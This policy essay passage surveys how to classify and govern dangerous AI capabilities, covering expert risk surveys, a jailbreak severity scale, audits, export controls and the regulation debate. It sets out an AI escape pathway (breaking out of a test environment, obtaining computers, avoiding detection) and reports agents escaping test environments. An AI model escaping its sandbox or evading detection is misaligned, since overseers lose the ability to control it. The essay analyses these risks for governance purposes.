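Some early evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one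 conversation in a thousand. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback might explain it. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, and it provides little evidence about whether society as a whole is losing control. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relied on user ratings could encourage the problem without noticing.

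Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. Their scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Workers might instead organise, governments might change course, and countries might adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

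This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the likely outcome. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist, and they think AI could make it harder for people to coordinate. Which side is right probably depends on whether people notice the loss while they can still reverse it. Either way, a capability threshold would give poor warning, because the danger could grow as people relied more on AI, even if the models stayed the same.

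### Where experts rank dangerous capabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare these dangers. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

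The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

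| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Dangerous capabilities came first, but their lead was too small to mean much. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, with 21.6% choosing them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

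There are reasons to doubt these high probabilities. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they had no forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The definition of catastrophe also covers both a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths. The first is much easier to imagine within five years, so 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people.

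The percentages can't be added together either. If competition leads a company to release a model with weak filters, and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, that disaster could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics. In the risk formula, these categories correspond roughly to the first three factors of a single threat model. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

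The 24 risks come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation and AI system failures, and 24 narrower categories. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is one of six categories in the domain of AI system failures, alongside AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Its definition includes every capability on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list of nine except long-term planning. Loss of human agency has a separate category in another domain, so the database can include slow disempowerment that involves no dangerous capability.

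Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause. They attribute 42% to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of people. About 62% arise after deployment and only 13% before it. These are shares of the risks described in the 74 frameworks. They don't measure how much harm each cause does, because the database doesn't record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The database is more useful as a checklist. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 categories, and a company could use the full list to find gaps in its own policy.

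### Choosing what to test

Estimates of long-term risk can also help evaluators decide which capabilities to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises OpenAI for modelling risks only after deciding what to track. Murray and colleagues would use risk models earlier, to find the steps where better tests would reduce uncertainty most.

Suppose an AI system could escape and keep running only if it broke out of its test environment, obtained computers and avoided detection for a month. Evaluators put the chance of the first step at 90% and the second at 80%, but their estimates for the third range from 1% to 50%. The chance of all three is therefore between 0.7% and 36%. Another test of the first step would barely narrow that range, so evaluators should test the system's ability to avoid detection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI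 Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

To assess slow scenarios such as gradual disempowerment, evaluators might track how many important decisions organisations leave to AI, or how much of national income still goes to workers. These measurements would be much more informative for this purpose than the usual tests, such as those of a model's reasoning.

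Critics may object that long-term scenarios are too speculative to guide decisions about AI capabilities. Nobody has data on human extinction, and a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* acknowledges that expert judgement may be necessary for rare and severe risks, but says that researchers have not adequately explored how to use it for frontier AI. Evaluators who choose tests based on poor guesses may neglect more ordinary dangers.

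*Dark Speculation* (2025) replies that companies or regulators will have to evaluate these risks anyway, so they should speculate systematically. It proposes alternating between describing plausible catastrophes and estimating their probability and the losses they would cause. Critics can then challenge a particular assumption more easily, though the process doesn't make the original guesses accurate.

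Justifying a test requires much less evidence than justifying a restriction on a model. In a scenario with a $100 billion loss, a $1 million test is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing that loss, while a $10 billion halt needs more than a 1 in 10 chance. But the costs of even cheap tests add up, and people can invent any number of frightening scenarios, so evaluators should prioritize scenarios whose early steps they can observe.

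Escape from human control is one such scenario. OpenAI considered the threat models for it immature in 2025, but its agents repeatedly escaped from test environments the following year. Those escapes are good evidence for the first step of the scenario and a good reason to test the later ones. They are much weaker evidence that an escaped system could survive for months or do permanent harm because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

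## What a common framework would need and who could set it

Two people can accept the same estimate of long-term risk and still disagree about whether to allow a capability. They may value its benefits differently, for example, or distrust whoever would make the decision. To settle such disagreements, a common framework would have to specify seven things:

1. the unit, meaning which model or system it covers, with which tools and users, and how narrowly it describes the task;
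2. a scale of harm that includes how long the harm lasts and whether people can reverse it;
3. a baseline, such as a date or a named product, for judging what the capability adds;
4. an account of the benefits and of who gets them;
5. a standard of evidence, including which tests count and who has to prove what;
6. a rule for conflicts, such as when a capability is both desirable and dangerous;
7. an authority that applies the other six, with a way to appeal against its decisions and a schedule for revising them.

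Existing documents have only some of these elements. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a dated baseline and a figure for severe harm, but no method for weighing benefits and no way to appeal decisions to anyone outside the company.

### Working alone for long periods

The ability to work alone for long periods is a good test case for the seven parts, because companies already sell it and it could also help a system escape human control.

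People could start defining the unit with the five-level scale of autonomy proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). At level 2, a system carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for extended periods with authority to act on the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources or create further agents. If the framework covered level 3 and above and set "extended" at eight hours, it would still need to specify whether that meant the system's running time or the time a person would need to do the same work. An agent that does a week's programming in 30 minutes would meet only the second definition. Running time matters more if the concern is that nobody is watching the agent, while human working time matters more if the concern is how much it can do before anyone checks.

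The scale of harm would have to run from a deleted folder to a system that nobody can shut down. Scales for cyberattacks already exist. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates attacks from one to five, put the attack that halted Jaguar Land Rover's factories in Category 3. It estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, across more than 5,000 organisations. That is about $2.5 billion, more than twice California's figure for a catastrophe but only about a hundredth of OpenAI's for severe harm. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes the American government's six-level scale, which runs from white to black. Both scales rate incidents, so neither suits gradual changes, such as an office's staff forgetting how to do the work they have handed to agents. People would also disagree about whether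 that is harm or progress.

Agreeing on a baseline is no easier. An employer might compare the agent with a contractor who has the same passwords and could also steal or make mistakes. A safety researcher might object that nobody can make ten thousand copies of a contractor overnight, and prefer to compare the agent with the AI systems of 2023. The agent's developer would probably compare it with agents already on sale.

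A randomised trial could measure the benefits. If the agent saved each user 20 hours a week but took five hours to check, each would gain 15 hours. People would still disagree about whether to subtract the wages a colleague lost as a result.

Suppose the evidence is that the agent completed 1,000 independent test runs without once trying to leave its test environment. Testers can then be 95% confident that it would try in no more than about 0.3% of similar runs. On a service with a million runs a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 attempts a day. Lowering that limit to three a day would take about a million test runs without an attempt.

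A rule for conflicts might let the agent work alone inside a company's own systems but require a person to approve payments and messages to outsiders. A software company would lose little under this rule, but a shopkeeper who wanted the agent to run an online shop overnight would lose most of the benefit. The shopkeeper might reasonably ask why a $20 refund needs the same approval as a $2 million transfer.

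Finally, the authority would have to revise its limits often. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks that agents can complete was doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, it would more than quadruple in a year. Frequent revision would keep the limits relevant, but it would also give companies more chances to lobby for looser ones.

More testing and clearer wording could settle much of the disagreement about the unit and the evidence. They would do less to settle disagreement about the scale of harm, the benefits and the rule for conflicts, where people differ about what matters.

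### Dual-use research in biology

Biologists have spent more than twenty years trying to classify work that can both protect and harm. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed in advance. They included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen spread and changing which species it infects.

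The government set up an advisory board but at first had no binding rule for reviewing such experiments. In 2011 the board learned that two laboratories had made versions of bird flu that could spread between ferrets and had already submitted their papers to journals. It asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind a few months later. In 2012 the government began requiring a review of federally funded work that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven listed effects.

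The short lists were easy to apply but left gaps. Mousepox was not among the 15, so the experiment that had caused alarm would not have qualified. A Canadian team later used synthetic DNA to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, but the American rules didn't apply because a company paid for the work.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also named seven outcomes of concern, most of them familiar from the Fink report. Two decades after that report, people largely agreed on which experiments were worrying but still disagreed about who should review them and how strictly.

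The precedent of the government's biology rules suggests that a list of dangerous AI capabilities is achievable, but enforcing the list may be harder than writing it. The government could enforce the biology rules by threatening to withhold grants. It has much less leverage over AI companies, which pay for most of their own research.

### A common score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been more successful. It rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams around the world use it. An advisory council to the American government commissioned it, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained it since 2005. Each score comes with a string of letters that records the choices behind it, so people who disagree about a flaw can see where they differ.

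In version 3.1, the basic score for most flaws is the sum of a number for impact and a number for how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Suppose an attacker can take complete control of a program over the internet without a password:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The total, rounded up, is 9.8, which counts as critical. If a second scorer thinks the victim would first have to click on something, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, which is only high, so one judgement can change a flaw's category. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people to rate flaws they had rated before, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

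The larger problem is that organisations treat the score as a measure of risk. FIRST warns against this because the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected computer does. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers had exploited only about 5.5% of the flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Yet the payment card industry, for example, makes merchants fix a flaw on their internet-facing systems if it scores 4.0 or more.

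CVSS succeeded partly because companies could adopt the scale without giving up any decisions, and FIRST could revise it when users complained. A scale for AI capabilities could spread in the same way, but people would probably turn its numbers into rules, as they did with CVSS, whether or not its designers intended that.

### Export control lists

Export controls are closer to a full framework because they attach a legal duty to each item on a list. The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each country then writes the lists into its own law.

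In 2013 the members added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", mainly to keep surveillance products away from repressive governments. They agreed on a description of these tools before they understood how defenders used them. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, security researchers pointed out that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a colleague abroad. The government went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule did not take effect until 2022.

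The lists change slowly because all members must agree, and Russia, as a member, can block updates. China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, is not a member. Companies can also design products to stay under an exact limit. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia made one that ran at 400. The government restricted that chip too a year later.

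The United States has moved from published rules to private letters in controlling AI models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a rule that would have controlled the export of some model weights. Just Security says that the restriction on Fable 5 a year later probably rested on the department's power to tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, and that the department doesn't publish such letters. A letter is much faster to issue than a published rule, but other companies can't learn from it what they have to do.

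### A severity scale for bypasses

After the restriction, Anthropic's main proposal was a draft severity scale for cyber "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards), published in early July 2026. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

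Scorers rate a bypass on four criteria and add up the scores. If the bypass gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Scorers may raise it, for example if the bypass reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that government agencies reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match their response to its severity.

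| Question about the bypass | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of task does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work when the model acts as an agent over many steps? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much skill and effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
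| How easily can people get hold of the method? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The overlap suggests that an agreed scale is possible. With one, Anthropic and the officials would have known which number they disagreed about in the argument over Fable 5. The scale would not have ended that argument, because they would have scored the capability gain very differently.

Anthropic's draft uses current tools as its baseline, as its Log4Shell example shows. Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it then would have been severe. Today the same bypass would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring against current tools is a sensible way to decide which bypass to fix first, but it has the usual weakness of a moving baseline.

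The draft also doesn't specify who assigns the scores. A company that rates bypasses of its own models has a reason to rate them low, and the ban on lowering a score does little to prevent this if the company also sets the minimum. Anthropic said it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google and invited other developers to join, but no finished version seems to have appeared by early December.

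### Tiered access and outside audits

Toh and Jain would control who may use a system by placing it in one of three tiers, for learning, research and development, or frontier systems. A regulator or an independent body would rate the system on four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record taken together. The system would go in the highest tier it reached on any of them.

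On their scale, an agent that acts on the outside world for long periods would tend towards the top tier, which is for vetted organisations whose use is fully logged. Applied strictly, this could keep ordinary people from using the persistent assistants that OpenAI presented in September. It would also rule out publishing the weights of any frontier model. Toh and Jain make a good case for withholding weights, citing researchers who removed the safety training from an open Meta model for less than $200. But the rule would achieve little unless China enforced it too.

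Outside audits could work without an agreed list of capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, since nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth.

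Companies usually pay the auditors who examine them, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and jobs in the industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

An audit can show that a company follows its own policy, but two companies with different thresholds can both pass with equally dangerous models and different safeguards. AI auditors have few agreed rules like those accountants use to measure profit, so they need at least a shared unit of measurement and a shared standard of evidence before people can compare their results.

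### International red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer may cross, whatever the benefit. In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several. They said, for example, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

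Such limits need very little weighing of benefits, which makes them easier for countries with different values to accept, but their terms still need to be defined. For example, OpenAI's Astra has broken into a well-defended browser without human guidance. It may already have crossed the scientists' line on cyberattacks if being "able" to carry out an attack means being able to do so in a test, but it may not have if the term means being able to do so despite the safeguards on the released product.

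*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same problem for bans on self-improvement. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves part of a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Companies do some of this every day, so banning all of it would stop much ordinary research, but exempting all of it would leave almost nothing for the ban to cover.

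Governments have found it easier to agree on how people use AI than on limits to its capabilities. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In a footnote to his November 2026 essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful even if neither country revealed what its models can do, but a limit on capabilities would require each to check the other's laboratories, probably at the levels of assurance that auditors cannot yet provide.

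### Why the parties have not agreed

A developer gains from a standard that it already meets and its rivals do not. Makers of steel electrical pipes had the same incentive around 1980, when they recruited some 230 people to attend an American standards meeting, where a proposal to approve plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. AI companies also bargain over details that cost them money. An early draft of the June 2026 executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allows up to 30. None of the three figures is based on a public estimate of how long a good test takes.

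Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge such compromises. Some is necessary, because a detailed public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an arrangement for its six member companies to share information about threats with one another. But the White House also kept its general framework for testing models secret after finalising it in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month. A coalition from the left and right asked for its release. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that developers of open models had largely missed the preview that big companies got. A government could keep the test questions secret and still publish what the tests measure, who runs them and what follows from a result.

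Rivalry between states has a similar effect. President Trump called off the signing of the first version of the order on 21 May, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical, so the worry changed little in the order, and it delayed the signing by less than two weeks. Rivalry probably has more influence on binding rules, since each government fears that its rivals will ignore them.

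Antitrust law is another obstacle to agreements between companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would make buildings unsafe. Courts might likewise reject a safety argument from AI companies that jointly delayed their models. Companies run much less legal risk if they share definitions and tests and then decide separately what to release, or if a law requires the delay. This may be one reason companies that want a slowdown keep asking the government to organise it.

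Even if all these obstacles disappeared, people with different values could use the same tests and the same scale of harm and still want different limits. Someone who thinks AI could soon cure major diseases will believe that every month of delay means more deaths, while someone who fears a permanent loss of human control will accept many months of delay to make that loss slightly less likely.

### Who claims the authority

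Companies, the American government, the European Commission and American states all claim some authority over frontier models, and they use it differently.

| Who | Who judges a model | Is the standard public? | What if a developer refuses? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The developer | Mostly | It answers mainly to customers, staff and investors | None outside the company |
| US government, order of 2 June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | No | Nothing, because taking part is voluntary | None in the order |
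| European Commission | The developer first, but the Commission can run its own tests | Yes, in the AI Act and its code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or limits on sales in the EU | EU courts |
| California and New York | The developer, under a policy it must publish | The law is public, but developers set their own thresholds | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | State courts |

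Companies have the best access to evidence and can change their policies within weeks. This speed is useful when models improve quickly, but it makes any consensus among companies fragile. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The same month, Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy. Companies also disagree about whether to act together. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI was willing to work with other leading developers with or without government support, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

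The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has federal agencies develop a secret test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners that get a model next. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes how much lasting administrative structure it creates. Ten days after the order, the restriction on Fable 5 showed that the government could also compel companies under a different law, which may make them less willing to refuse a voluntary request.

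The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that research centres with security clearances and no funding from developers assess the models, while the government keeps the final decision. This would take more time and money but give the government a second opinion without making the tests public. The proposal does not cover appeals, so it would not help a company challenge the result.

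The Commission has the strongest written powers of the four. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission can't stop them from releasing a model elsewhere. Its code of practice also relies on companies to set their own risk tiers, so the standard it would enforce is much less clear than its power to punish.

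California and New York regulate many of the same AI developers, mainly by requiring them to publish policies and report incidents. This helps outsiders compare companies, but the laws don't require either state to decide which capabilities are acceptable. The laws' future is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

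### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress give the federal government much more authority. His outline includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that under his plan companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

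Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulation can do this by imposing fixed costs. Audits and risk reports that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would also cost Anthropic less than its rivals. A speed limit could help the leading companies too, because challengers bound by the same limit would find it harder to catch up.

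Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

Amodei argues that AI's risks depend on how people build it, and that companies under commercial pressure will not all slow down without a law. Parts of his plan would go against Anthropic's own interests. Evaluators with the same access as employees could discover things the company would prefer to hide, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. A waiting period would most hurt the companies that gain most from using their models for research, and Anthropic is probably one of them. Anthropic has begun to follow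 some of the proposals voluntarily.

The details of a law would be better evidence of regulatory capture than the motive behind Amodei's proposal or the support of other companies, neither of which can settle the question. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits at the same time as Amodei, but one would expect that both if the danger is real and if the largest companies want to keep others out. A law looks more like capture if the companies write the tests, if small developers must bear the full cost whatever their models can do, or if only existing members can propose changes. The charge is weaker if the duties depend on a model's abilities, an independent body measures them, and a newcomer or a maker of open models can appeal. Amodei's outline leaves much of this open, so it is fair to warn that the law could become regulatory capture, but not yet accurate to call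 it that.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by AI could sue its maker, to a system of approvals. Strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability has the advantage that courts can judge a harm after it happens, so nobody has to define a dangerous capability in advance. It also gives large companies less opportunity to write rules that suit them. It would work well when an AI agent deletes a customer's records, but much less well for a pandemic started with AI's help, since the victims might never learn which model the attacker used and the damage could exceed everything the model's maker owns. Liability and advance testing can work together, as they do for medicines.

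The choice may depend on what can become law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that many members of the new Congress want strict rules but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Common definitions, incident reports and independent testing are probably more likely to pass than a power to stop training, and Congress could adopt them without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.
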